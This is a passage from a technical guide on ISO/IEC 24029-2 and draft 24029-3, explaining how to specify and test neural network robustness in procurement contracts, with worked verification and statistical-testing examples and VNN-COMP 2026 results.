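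Two of the published definitions need care. ISO/IEC define sensitivity as above, but their note to the definition contradicts it by describing a more sensitive network as "less likely to change its outputs when input changes are informative". ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of the same title described sensitivity as responding to an informative change. Most likely, an editor copied "less likely" from the matching note on stability. The published entry for "model checking" is also wrong. It reads "formal expression of a theory", which was the draft's definition of "model". A contract that uses either term should include its own definition.

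### Requirements on how to state a claim

The clause of the standard that sets out the four properties contains a handful of requirements:

- A set of clearly defined attributes shall determine the domain.
- To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, the assessor shall express a stability property.
- A stability criterion shall define at least the domain and the output values on which the assessor measured it, and the stability property expected.
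- A sensitivity analysis shall cover a domain if its purpose is to determine whether the network stays bounded.
- A sensitivity criterion shall define at least its domain and the thresholds to check.
- When assessors compare networks by stability, sensitivity or relevance, the networks shall perform the same task, and the criterion shall apply to the same domain and prove the same objective.

SC 42 tightened some of these provisions between the draft and publication. The 2022 draft used the weaker word "needs" in its sentences on the domain and on comparing networks by stability.

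Several points that matter to a buyer are only recommendations. The robustness specification should set limits for the attributes, the training data should be representative of the data expected in use, and a relevance criterion should state its domain and expected results.

None of the requirements sets a level of robustness. A supplier could choose one easy photograph, allow shifts of one unit, prove that the label is stable, and meet every requirement that applies. If a contract requires only conformity with ISO/IEC 24029-2, the buyer therefore gets a properly worded claim whose content the supplier has chosen.

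### How a verifier reaches an answer

A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to verify by hand. Its neurons use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − 1.8 × h2

The classification is correct when y is above 0. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.3, h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0.2 and y is 0.44. The verifier must check whether y stays above 0 when each input changes by up to a stated amount.

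Abstract interpretation passes sets of numbers through the network instead of single numbers. The simplest sets are intervals. If each input can change by up to 0.05, then x1 + x2 lies between 0.70 and 0.90, and x1 − x2 lies between 0.10 and 0.30. The lowest y that these intervals allow is 0.70 − 1.8 × 0.30 = 0.16. This is above 0, so the classification is correct for every input in the range.

If each input can change by up to 0.1, the sum lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the difference between 0 and 0.4. The lower bound on y is now 0.6 − 1.8 × 0.4 = −0.12, so the result is inconclusive. The network may still be safe, because the bound combines values that cannot occur together. A sum of 0.6 occurs only when x1 is 0.4, and a difference of 0.4 occurs only when x1 is 0.6.

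A solver can settle the question exactly. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) looks for an input that meets a list of conditions. Here the conditions are the two input ranges, the three equations and y at or below 0. If no such input exists, the property holds. Each ReLU gives the solver two cases, on and off:

1. The sum is never below 0.6, so the first neuron is always on.
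2. With the second neuron on, the equations reduce to y = −0.8 × x1 + 2.8 × x2. The lowest value in the range is 0.08, at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2.
3. The second neuron is off only where x1 is no larger than x2. In this range that happens at a single point, x1 = x2 = 0.4, where y is 0.8.

No case brings y down to 0, so the solver has a proof. Mixed-integer linear programming gives the same result by representing each neuron's two cases with a variable that is either 0 or 1 and finding the smallest possible y. That minimum is 0.08, so the assessor also learns how much margin there is.

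Exact methods are hard to scale because the number of cases can double with every neuron. A network with 300 neurons could have 2 to the power of 300 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers therefore combine bounds with case-splitting, which is called branch and bound. In the example, a single interval calculation over the whole range of x1 could not prove robustness, but the verifier could split the range into three pieces, from 0.4 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.55 and from 0.55 to 0.6. The interval bounds on these pieces are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.03, all above 0, so the proof succeeds.

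The property is false for changes of up to 0.2. The input x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.1 is a counterexample because it is in the range and gives h1 = 0.8, h2 = 0.6 and y = −0.28. Verifiers commonly run an attack program to search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof.

The largest change for which the example network remains stable is about 0.122, but a verifier that uses plain intervals can prove stability only up to about 0.078. Between these values, a supplier with such a crude verifier would fail to prove that the network is stable, even though it is.

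Reachability analysis repeats such calculations over time. The verifier starts with a set of states, bounds the actions the network could take from them, and uses the environment model to bound the next states. It repeats this process until it reaches the time limit or the set includes a failure state. Overestimates accumulate from step to step, so a safe system may appear able to fail.

Model checking explores every reachable state of a finite-state model. If it finds a forbidden state, the path to it is the counterexample. ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes the use of model checking for recurrent networks, which process sequences and keep an internal memory. The assessor first trains a simpler finite-state model to approximate the network, then checks that model. The resulting proof applies to the network only as far as the approximation is accurate.

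### What verifiers could handle in 2026

ISO/IEC concede that formal methods can have trouble scaling but maintain that they apply to all types of neural network. An annual competition tests how far that is true. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how 13 verifiers performed on rented cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. They were spread over 24 benchmarks, up from 16 in the previous round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

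The winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 questions, or 94 per cent, using branch and bound on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Its results varied a great deal between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
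| Safety filter for sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
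| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's number of parameters (its stored weights and similar values) is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the table has as many inputs as the truck classifier, and the winner answered all 18 questions about it. But some of those questions let only a single pixel change, so the result is weak evidence about a property that lets every pixel change. The transformers, a newer architecture that ISO/IEC single out as hard to verify, are about 2,000 times smaller than that network, and the team that proposed the benchmark had already made them shallow and narrow. The winner still left more than a third of the questions about them undecided.

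No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, and the winning tool found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 questions, which allowed shifts of between 1 and 15 units. One of the networks classifies 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, and a buyer who had seen only that figure would not have expected these results.

These percentages don't predict how a verifier will do on a buyer's own photographs, because the proposers selected the questions and the teams tune their tools. For the photographs with 100 classes, the proposers made the benchmark harder by removing every image that a basic method could verify. One organiser entered a deliberately simple verifier as a baseline. It answered 46 per cent of the questions, which may be closer to what a test laboratory without specialist knowledge would achieve.

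### False proofs and rounding errors

A verifier is sound if it never reports a proof of something false. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track, counting invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Ladner and colleagues count 955 wrong answers from Agate, whose developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Running the network easily exposes an invalid counterexample, but a false proof can go unnoticed because the right answer to a hard question is usually unknown.

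Some benchmarks address this by using problems constructed to have a known answer. SoundnessBench contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard attacks have difficulty finding. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on its 60 questions, and the winner's only error in the main track was also on this benchmark.

When the correct answers are unknown, even experts may be unable to tell a better verifier from a faulty one. On the vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the winner reported 123. The benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may all be right, but a buyer should not accept a delivery based on them without an independent check.

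It is getting easier to build a second tool to check a verifier's results. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 92 per cent of the questions and got none wrong. Two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

The word "verified" can also cover weaker results. SobolBox, another entrant, reports that a property holds when its search of sampled inputs finds no violation. Its developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. A contract should require a sound method with a deterministic guarantee, so that a supplier cannot present a statistical result as a proof.

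Rounding errors can invalidate a proof even when the verifier's logic is correct. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer works from left to right, but to 1 if it does the subtraction first. Many verifiers model the network with exact numbers, while the delivered network computes with rounded ones, perhaps in a different order on each type of processor.

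*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) raises this concern about verifying deployed networks, building on earlier research into how the order of operations affects results on parallel computers. One response is to certify the rounded calculation itself, which is the subject of *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). The developers of PyRAT, which came third in the competition, say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they do not claim this for graphics processors.

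The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 a counterexample had to lie exactly within the stated input limits, and the organisers ran it on a fixed version of the software. If the output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computer.

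A contract can copy this rule. It can also avoid most borderline cases by requiring a margin. In the two-neuron network, requiring y to be above 0.01 instead of above 0 reduces the largest provable change only from 0.122 to 0.119.

### Changes at deployment

ISO/IEC 24029-2 treats deployment as a separate stage of the life cycle, between validation and operation, and lists changes in robustness as a topic for monitoring. Deployment matters because the formal approach starts with a mathematical model that must precisely capture all possible behaviours of the system. If the supplier rounds the weights for an onboard computer, the proof may no longer apply.

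Suppose the two-neuron network has to run on a small chip that stores weights as whole numbers, so the supplier rounds 1.8 to 2. With the original weight, the exact minimum of y was 0.08 for changes of up to 0.1. With the rounded weight, the input x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.2 gives 0.8 − 2 × 0.4 = 0, which is no longer above 0. The proof is correct for the original network but does not apply to the one on the chip.

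Real rounding is usually much finer than this, but real networks also have many more weights to round. As with a statistical test, the supplier should verify the delivered version and repeat the verification after any retraining, compression or change of processor. The proof report can include a cryptographic fingerprint of the network file so that both parties can confirm they have the same version. The fingerprint doesn't cover the processor or the software that runs the file, so the report should name those as well.

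### Using a proof as an acceptance test

Once the parties agree on the statement to prove, a proof or a counterexample gives a clear pass or fail for one photograph. A proof covers every permitted change, so the result does not depend on which noise a test sampled. ISO/IEC 24029-2 therefore helps a buyer define the property and the domain more than the technical report does. The contract must still specify the size of the perturbation, the threshold, most of the test procedure and the consequence of failure.

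The natural measure for a whole test set is certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose labels a verifier proves stable. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specially so that their robustness could be proved. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5 per cent correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0 per cent for shifts of about two units. A network trained for shifts of eight units classified 57.2 per cent correctly, with 35.5 per cent certified. Ordinary networks classify well over 90 per cent of these photographs correctly, so a buyer who insists on proofs may have to accept a less accurate product.

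Certified accuracy still depends on which photographs the testers choose, so the percentage has sampling error even though the individual proofs do not. The contract therefore needs the same allowance for chance as it would for any other test on a sample.

The contract also needs a rule for inconclusive results. The same researchers gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per photograph, and it ran out of time on 5 per cent of 60,000 questions. For a wider version of the two-unit network, it ran out of time on 14.3 per cent, leaving certified accuracy at 60.3 per cent. If every undecided photograph were stable, the true figure would be 74.6 per cent for the wider network and 72.6 per cent for the original, so the results don't show which network is more robust. Whether the wider network meets a threshold of 65 per cent depends on whether the contract counts undecided photographs as successes or failures.

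Counting undecided cases as failures gives the supplier a reason to deliver a network that is easy to verify, but it may also cause a sound product to be rejected. The parties have to decide who bears that risk before they sign. They should also specify the verifier, its version and settings, the computer and the time limit, since each can change the number of undecided cases. At 20 minutes per photograph, a test on 1,000 photographs could take one machine two weeks.

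Physical changes are harder to specify in a contract clause than pixel shifts. If a clause represented a camouflage net over a truck by letting every pixel on the truck take any value from 0 to 255, the allowed images would include a picture of a bus, which a network should not label "truck". Real camouflage produces only a tiny part of that set, and nobody has a formula that separates it from the rest. The property to be proved is therefore either false for any sensible network or too narrow to cover the nets an enemy might use.

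Researchers have made some progress with changes that can be written as a formula. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the task is to prove that an image's label stays the same when an indoor camera moves slightly. The winner answered 99 of the 100 questions, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark uses a second neural network to generate distorted versions of handwritten digits, and the winner answered all 72 questions. Such a proof covers only the distortions that the generator can produce, so the buyer has to check whether those distortions are realistic.

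Light haze may be a more promising case for the truck classifier. A simple formula blends every pixel with a uniform grey, and a verifier can treat the strength of the blend, a single number, as the only input that changes. Real fog is patchy and thickens with distance, so the proof would supplement, not replace, a test on foggy photographs.

### Small networks with meaningful inputs

The case for formal methods is much stronger for networks such as those in the ACAS Xu benchmark. These 45 networks advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the encounter between two aircraft. An engineer can write a requirement directly in terms of these inputs, for example that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof then covers every such encounter within the stated ranges,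 including those never tested in flight or simulation.

In the original research on these networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs did not finish. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 cases within the limit of 116 seconds each. When a property is refuted, as 47 were, the buyer gets five numbers that describe a specific encounter, which an engineer can replay in a simulator to decide whether it matters. In an acceptance dispute, this is far better evidence than results from a test set that one side considers unrepresentative.

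The engineering company Collins Aerospace proposed a benchmark, intended to meet certification authorities' demands, on estimating the remaining life of aircraft components from sensor readings. One of the properties it checks is monotonicity, which requires the estimate to move in a consistent direction as a reading increases. Seven tools solved all 62 problems in the benchmark.

A proof about the network does not cover the rest of the aircraft. If a faulty sensor reports the wrong distance, the network can respond correctly to that input and still give the wrong advice for the actual encounter. A reachability analysis can account for sensor errors and the pilot's delay, but only if the environment model includes them. The contract should therefore identify that model and specify who approves it.

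## ISO/IEC 24029-3: measuring robustness with statistical methods

Statistical methods work on sampled data, so a buyer can use them for fog, camouflage and other changes that no formula describes. ISO/IEC 24029-3 covers these methods, but SC 42 has not finished it. DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, the German project page, dates the start of work to 22 August 2023. BSI published the British edition for public comment, *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), on 2 February 2026. In mid-2026, after the April vote, ISO/IEC still listed a 16-page draft but no final draft or published edition. The public text is therefore the draft of 8 December 2025, and a buyer should check for a later version before using this one.

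The draft contains many "shall" sentences, so a supplier could either meet or fail its requirements. Citing it by heading is more reliable than citing it by number, because the cross-references in the public copy do not match the printed numbers. For example, the reference for the definition of a domain leads to a passage about handing control to a human operator.

### Duties from planning to retirement

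ISO/IEC attach duties to each stage of a system's life:

| Stage | Required | Recommended or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Specify robustness objectives and metrics; set thresholds and justify them | A formal description of each type of disturbance, its variability and its intensity |
| Design and development | Describe the data; set any missing thresholds; add thresholds for new risks | The organisation can adjust the risks and the domain |
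| Verification and validation | Cover as much of the domain as possible with representative data; test each part of it against its threshold; test perturbations separately where possible, and in meaningful combinations | Keeping the test data independent of the training data |
| Deployment | In any check of changed arithmetic, consider each operation and any reordering, where applicable | Making that check at all |
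| Operation | Regularly collect representative data and test against the same thresholds | The frequency, which depends on the risk |
| Continuous learning | Test the updated network on both old and new data, and keep the results | The frequency, as above |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the earlier assessments; document how the network and the domain have changed | Using data that represent current use |
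| Retirement | Nothing | A final assessment, to help with the design of a successor |

Some of the most important protections for a buyer are in the right-hand column. A network can memorise its training photographs, so a test that includes them will overstate its performance. Yet the draft only recommends keeping the training and test sets apart, "as far as is reasonably practical". The check on rounding at deployment is also only a recommendation. A contract should make both mandatory.

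The timing of the threshold is another weak point. If the organisation sets none at inception, it must set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A supplier could therefore find that its classifier labels 84 per cent of trucks correctly in fog, set the threshold at 80 per cent, write a justification and pass the later assessment. This would still meet the requirement to fix the threshold before the assessment. A buyer can prevent this by writing the threshold into the contract.

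The draft also requires the organisation to document whether it is assessing in-domain robustness, which concerns rare or difficult conditions within the intended domain, or out-of-domain robustness. The example is a speech recogniser built for German as spoken in Germany. Background noise and rare technical words are in-domain difficulties, while Austrian German is outside the domain. Testing the recogniser on Austrian speakers does not extend the supplier's promise to them, but the results show users what to expect.

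A change in the mix of inputs also matters. Suppose the truck classifier finds 95 per cent of trucks in clear air and 85 per cent in fog. On a test set where 80 per cent of the photographs are clear and the rest are foggy, it scores 93 per cent. In a winter when only 20 per cent are clear, it will score 87 per cent, although the network has not changed. This is a good reason for the draft's requirement to judge each part of the domain separately.

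### Performance drop

The most direct of the draft's five families of measure is the performance drop, which compares performance under normal and changed conditions, as the technical report also describes. The draft adds that if the drop is lower than the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" for that property.

ISO/IEC do not specify whether the drop in performance is absolute or relative. A classifier that goes from 60 per cent in clear air to 56 per cent in fog has lost 4 percentage points, or 6.7 per cent of its original performance. It passes a threshold of "5 per cent" if the drop is measured in absolute terms, but fails if it is measured in relative terms.

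Either reading can favour the worse product:

| Network | Clear | Fog | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 88% | 7 points | 7.4% |
| B | 60% | 58% | 2 points | 3.3% |
| C | 90% | 86% | 4 points | 4.4% |

If the drop is limited to 5 points, or to 5 per cent, B passes and A fails, although A finds 30 more of every hundred trucks in fog than B does. Network C may be the more likely problem in practice. It passes despite being worse than A in both conditions, so a supplier with network A could meet the contract by making its product worse in clear air. A contract that limits the drop also needs to set a minimum level of performance in each condition.

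A measured drop in accuracy also includes sampling error from both tests. If A gets 950 of 1,000 clear photographs right and 880 of another 1,000 taken in fog, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from about 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points. A limit of 5 points lies inside that interval, so the test does not show whether A is over the limit.

Pairs of photographs give a more precise estimate. The draft describes "minimal pairs", in which a normal and an abnormal input differ only in the condition under test. Suppose the testers add artificial fog to the same 1,000 clear photographs, and 75 labels change from right to wrong while 5 change from wrong to right. The drop is again 7 points, but the interval narrows to between 5.3 and 8.7 points, which is enough to show a breach. Testers can rarely get such pairs with real fog, because the truck and the aircraft have moved by the time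 it arrives. The parties may have to choose between a precise estimate for artificial fog and a less precise one for real fog.

The performance measure has to suit the task, and ISO/IEC 24029-3 refers to other documents for this. For classification, regression, clustering and recommendation, the document is ISO/IEC TS 4213. According to ISO's work list, the published version of TS 4213 covers only classification, and the revision for all four tasks is, like 24029-3, a draft. The document for language systems is at an earlier stage. A buyer of a truck classifier can use the published version of TS 4213, but a buyer of a network that estimates engine life would be relying on both drafts.

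### Targeted tests of one disturbance

When testers understand a disturbance well enough to reproduce it, they can count how often the network responds badly to it. ISO/IEC take their examples from CheckList, a 2020 method by Ribeiro and colleagues for testing language software. To test stability against typing errors, a tester swaps neighbouring letters at random and checks whether the output changes. If a program classifies whether a text is positive, a tester can add a positive phrase at the end and check that the program's confidence in "positive" does not fall by more than a set amount.

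These tests do not always need labelled data, because the tester compares two outputs with each other. A tester could rotate 10,000 unlabelled aerial photographs by 5 degrees and count how often the network's output changes, without knowing which photographs show trucks. This saves a great deal of money on labelling but, as with a stability proof, an acceptance test should also require the output to be correct.

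The draft's threshold here is a failure rate, so the contract has to define what counts as one trial. Otherwise, a supplier could lower the rate by testing each photograph at ten angles, nine of them easy, and counting each angle as a trial. If the buyer cares whether the network ever misses a truck as the aircraft turns, a photograph should count as a failure when the network fails at any of the ten angles.

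ISO/IEC are more cautious about testing networks that control something over many steps. They warn that sampling may miss sequences that lead to a failure state, and that the probability of missing one is hard to assess. They recommend statistical testing of sequences only when the output space is small and the tests include enough sequences to cover it.

### Separability and curvature: for comparison only

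Separability methods estimate how much an input must change before the network's decision changes. The draft's example, a 2022 method by Xiong and Zhang, uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the truck score leads the next score by 0.40 and the lead can shrink by at most 0.10 for each unit of change in the input, the label stays the same for any change of less than 4 units.

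That upper limit is hard to find. The method samples points around the photograph, measures the slope at each one, and estimates the steepest slope using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the sample misses a place where the lead shrinks by 0.20 per unit, the label is guaranteed only for changes smaller than 2 units, and the reported figure of 4 is too high.

A similar method, which also used extreme value theory, has failed in this way. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out that its estimated lower bound on the change needed to fool a network was often higher than a known upper bound. The method therefore reported some distances as safe where a successful attack already existed.

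Curvature methods assume that realistic inputs lie on a relatively simple surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible inputs. The outputs form a surface too, and the argument is that a flatter output surface means a more robust network, since small changes in the input then have less effect. The draft cites a 2024 method by Sekmen and Bilgin that uses both the training data and the outputs. ISO/IEC make the argument conditional on the assumption about the inputs, which a buyer will struggle to check for aerial photographs.

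ISO/IEC state that methods in both families "should be used to compare robustness of different models and not in isolation". Neither family has a pass mark, so a buyer could use them to choose between bidders but could not reasonably reject a delivery for having a curvature of 3.1. Comparisons also need care, because a separability estimate may be too high for one network and roughly right for another. It would be safer to use the ranking to decide which networks to test harder.

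### Estimating very rare failures

The remaining family, statistical reliability engineering, estimates the probability that a random disturbance will make a network violate a stated property. It comes from fields where engineers must assess failures too rare to observe by ordinary testing. The draft cites two methods that apply it to neural networks.

The method of Webb and colleagues requires the network, a score that shows how close an input is to breaking the property, and an input model that gives the probability of each disturbance. For the truck classifier, the score could be the lead of "truck" over the next label, with a failure when the lead falls to zero. The input model could be random noise of up to two units on each of the photograph's 150,528 numbers. The result is the probability that this noise changes the label.

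Plain sampling works badly when that share is tiny. If it is four in ten million, a tester needs 2.5 million runs on average to see one failure and 50 million to see 20. Multi-level splitting breaks the problem into steps that are each easy to estimate:

1. The tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of the photograph and ranks them by their lead.
2. The tester keeps the 100 copies with the smallest leads. If these are all below 0.70, then about a tenth of all noise patterns bring the lead below 0.70.
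3. The program duplicates the survivors to make 1,000 again, then changes the noise on each copy in many small random steps. It refuses any step that takes the lead back above 0.70, and accepts the others at rates that preserve the original noise probabilities. This gives 1,000 varied samples from the worst tenth.
4. The program repeats the selection. The worst tenth of these copies might have leads below 0.55, the next worst tenth below 0.42, and so on.
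5. When at least a tenth of the copies are misclassified, the program stops and multiplies the fractions from all the rounds.

Suppose the program keeps a tenth of the copies in each of six rounds and then finds that the network misclassifies 40 per cent of the copies. The estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or four in ten million. With 100 small steps per copy in each round, the estimate takes about 600,000 runs of the network.

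If the network never failed, the program would never stop selecting. Webb and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability and report zero once the running estimate falls below it. A reported zero means "less than the minimum", so a contract that uses this method has to state the minimum.

They tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. A formal verifier had already settled 500 properties, of which 172 had counterexamples. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples per property missed the counterexamples for 8 of the 172. Splitting found counterexamples for all 172 and reported zero for the other 328, typically in about 3 seconds per property instead of 3 minutes. It also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, taking 5 to 15 minutes per estimate.

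Keeping a larger share of the copies in each round of multi-level splitting biased the estimates, and photographs with more inputs needed more small steps. A supplier and a buyer who use different settings may therefore get different probabilities for the same network.

Another of their experiments supports testing at more than one strength of disturbance. They tracked the robustness of a handwritten-digit classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The training made it more robust to changes of 0.2, but after about 20 rounds its robustness to changes of 0.3 began to decline. A supplier who trains for the strength named in the contract could therefore deliver a network that has become less robust to stronger disturbances.

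The draft's other method gives a pass or a fail. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) describes a test in which the user chooses a critical probability and a significance level. The significance level is the highest acceptable chance of passing a network whose failure probability is at or above the critical one. The French defence innovation agency helped to fund the work.

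Their program keeps a few noisy copies, sometimes only two. At each step it replaces the copy furthest from failure with a new one that is closer to failure. The network passes if at least one copy has still not failed after a stated number of steps. For a critical probability of one in ten billion and a significance level of 1 per cent, two copies need at most 64 steps, or about 2,600 runs of the network if each replacement takes 40. Plain sampling would need about 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same conclusion. The difference is so large because the number of steps grows only logarithmically as the critical probability falls.

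Testing ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, on large photographs took about 1,500 runs and 34 seconds per photograph at the lowest noise level. The classifier passed on 81 of 100 photographs at that level and on 59 at three times that level.

These passes are weaker than proofs. Tit and colleagues applied their method to 225 cases from the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and 118 passed. An exact verifier had proved 107 of these, left two unresolved, and found the other nine to be false. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so running the test again would not have exposed the errors. Tit and colleagues attribute the errors to a critical probability that was still too high. Their guarantee also assumes that each replacement copy is effectively independent of the others, which is strictly true only after a very large number of small changes.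 The program may therefore have missed some regions.

Research has continued since the papers in the draft's bibliography. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, by Tit, Furon and Rousset, adds information about the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, instead of treating the network as a closed box. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of robustness. A contract should name the exact method and version, because "statistical reliability engineering" covers all of these.

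The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 puts two measures of uncertainty, Shannon entropy and Monte Carlo dropout, under the same heading, and neither gives a failure probability. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its scores across the possible classes. Scores of 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 have an entropy of 0.48 bits, while scores of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07 have 1.27 bits. The draft links low entropy to robustness, but the entropy is still 0.48 bits if the 0.92 is for "bus" and the image shows a truck. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with different neurons switched off at random and measures how much the output varies. The output can also be wrong when it varies little. Both measures may help to decide when an operator should check an output, but neither should be used to decide acceptance.

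### Setting a threshold and choosing a sample size

For performance drops, targeted tests and reliability methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires a threshold to be set before the assessment, based on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice. It gives no values, so the buyer has to choose them.

A buyer can set the highest tolerable failure rate by considering the consequences of a miss. Suppose a unit expects to photograph about 200 trucks a day in fog, and its analysts can use other sources to make up for missing ten of them. The highest tolerable failure rate is then 5 per cent. The buyer can cite this reasoning if the supplier calls the figure arbitrary, and it satisfies the draft's requirement for a justification.

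The draft also gives no sample size or confidence level, although both affect who wins a dispute. Confidence intervals appear only in an example about bootstrapping, where the developer retrains the network on many resampled versions of the training data and compares the results. This comparison shows how much the training method depends on the data, but doesn't measure the specific network that the supplier delivers.

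The arithmetic is simplest when no failures occur. A network with a true failure rate of 1 per cent passes one trial with probability 0.99, and 299 independent trials with probability 0.99 to the power of 299, just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees no failures in 299 trials can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. To support a rate below 0.1 per cent with the same confidence, the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate.

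This test is hard on suppliers, because a network with a true failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the 1 per cent limit, still has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Allowing one failure reduces this risk, but the test then needs 473 trials to give the buyer the same confidence.

Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the network fails on 40 of 1,000 photographs. The measured rate is 4 per cent, so under the draft the system "shall be considered robust". But a network with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent would produce 40 or fewer failures about 8 per cent of the time, so the result is not enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the network complies. That would require 38 or fewer failures.

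The choice of rule changes each side's chances considerably:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing if the raw rate must be below 5% (at most 49 failures) | Chance of passing if the test must show compliance at 95% confidence (at most 38 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | over 99% | 94% |
| 4% | 93% | 41% |
| 5% | 48% | 4% |
| 6% | 8% | under 1% |

Under the stricter rule, a supplier who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to build a network with a true failure rate of about 3 per cent, and will price the bid to match. Under the raw rule, the buyer will sometimes have to accept a network that is over the limit. The contract could instead allow rejection only when the test shows a breach with 95 per cent confidence, which takes at least 63 failures. A result of 39 to 62 failures shows neither compliance nor a breach. With 10,000 photographs, this range shrinks from 2.4 percentage points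 to about 0.7, so a larger test set protects both parties. A contract could provide for testing more photographs when the first result falls within the range, if it fixes the decision rule for the enlarged test beforehand.

All these figures assume independent trials. Three hundred video frames may show only 30 different trucks, with ten frames of each. If the network either finds a truck in all ten frames or misses it in all ten, the tester has only 30 independent trials, and zero failures would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent. The contract should therefore define a trial as a truck, a flight or a day, whichever is plausibly independent, rather than as an image file.

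The total sample size also grows with the number of conditions. Testing five perturbations singly and in every pair takes 15 tests. At 299 photographs per test, the buyer needs 4,485, and some combinations, such as snow with motion blur, may be hard to collect. If a network has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test and the results are independent, it has only a 46 per cent chance of passing all 15. The draft requires each part of the domain to be compared with its own threshold, but the parties still have to decide whether one failed condition is enough for rejection.

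SC 42 may eventually provide more help. ISO's work list includes technical specifications on the reliability of AI systems and on quantifying uncertainty, both at an early stage.

### Random noise and deliberate attack

The draft treats adversarial robustness as a kind of in-domain robustness. It has only two sentences under the heading "Measuring adversarial robustness", and both use "can", so they require nothing. According to the first, testers can measure adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate under a fixed maximum perturbation. The second lists ways to produce the perturbation: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis". The bibliography has no entry for the last of these.

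FGSM shifts every number in the photograph at once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that lowers the truck score. PGD takes many smaller steps, recalculates the directions after each one, and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the limit. Testers often repeat PGD from several random starting points. PGD usually finds more failures than FGSM because the direction that lowers the score can change as the image changes.

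The draft does not specify how strong the attack must be or when the tester may stop searching. A supplier who uses only FGSM, or PGD with five steps and one starting point, can therefore report a much lower misclassification rate than a tester who uses PGD with 200 steps and 20 starting points, even though both followed the draft.

The rate can also be calculated in more than one way, so a contract has to specify which it uses. If the network mislabels 50 of 1,000 photographs before any attack, and the attack makes it mislabel another 100, the misclassification rate is 15 per cent across all the photographs, but the attack's success rate is 10.5 per cent across the 950 that the network had labelled correctly.

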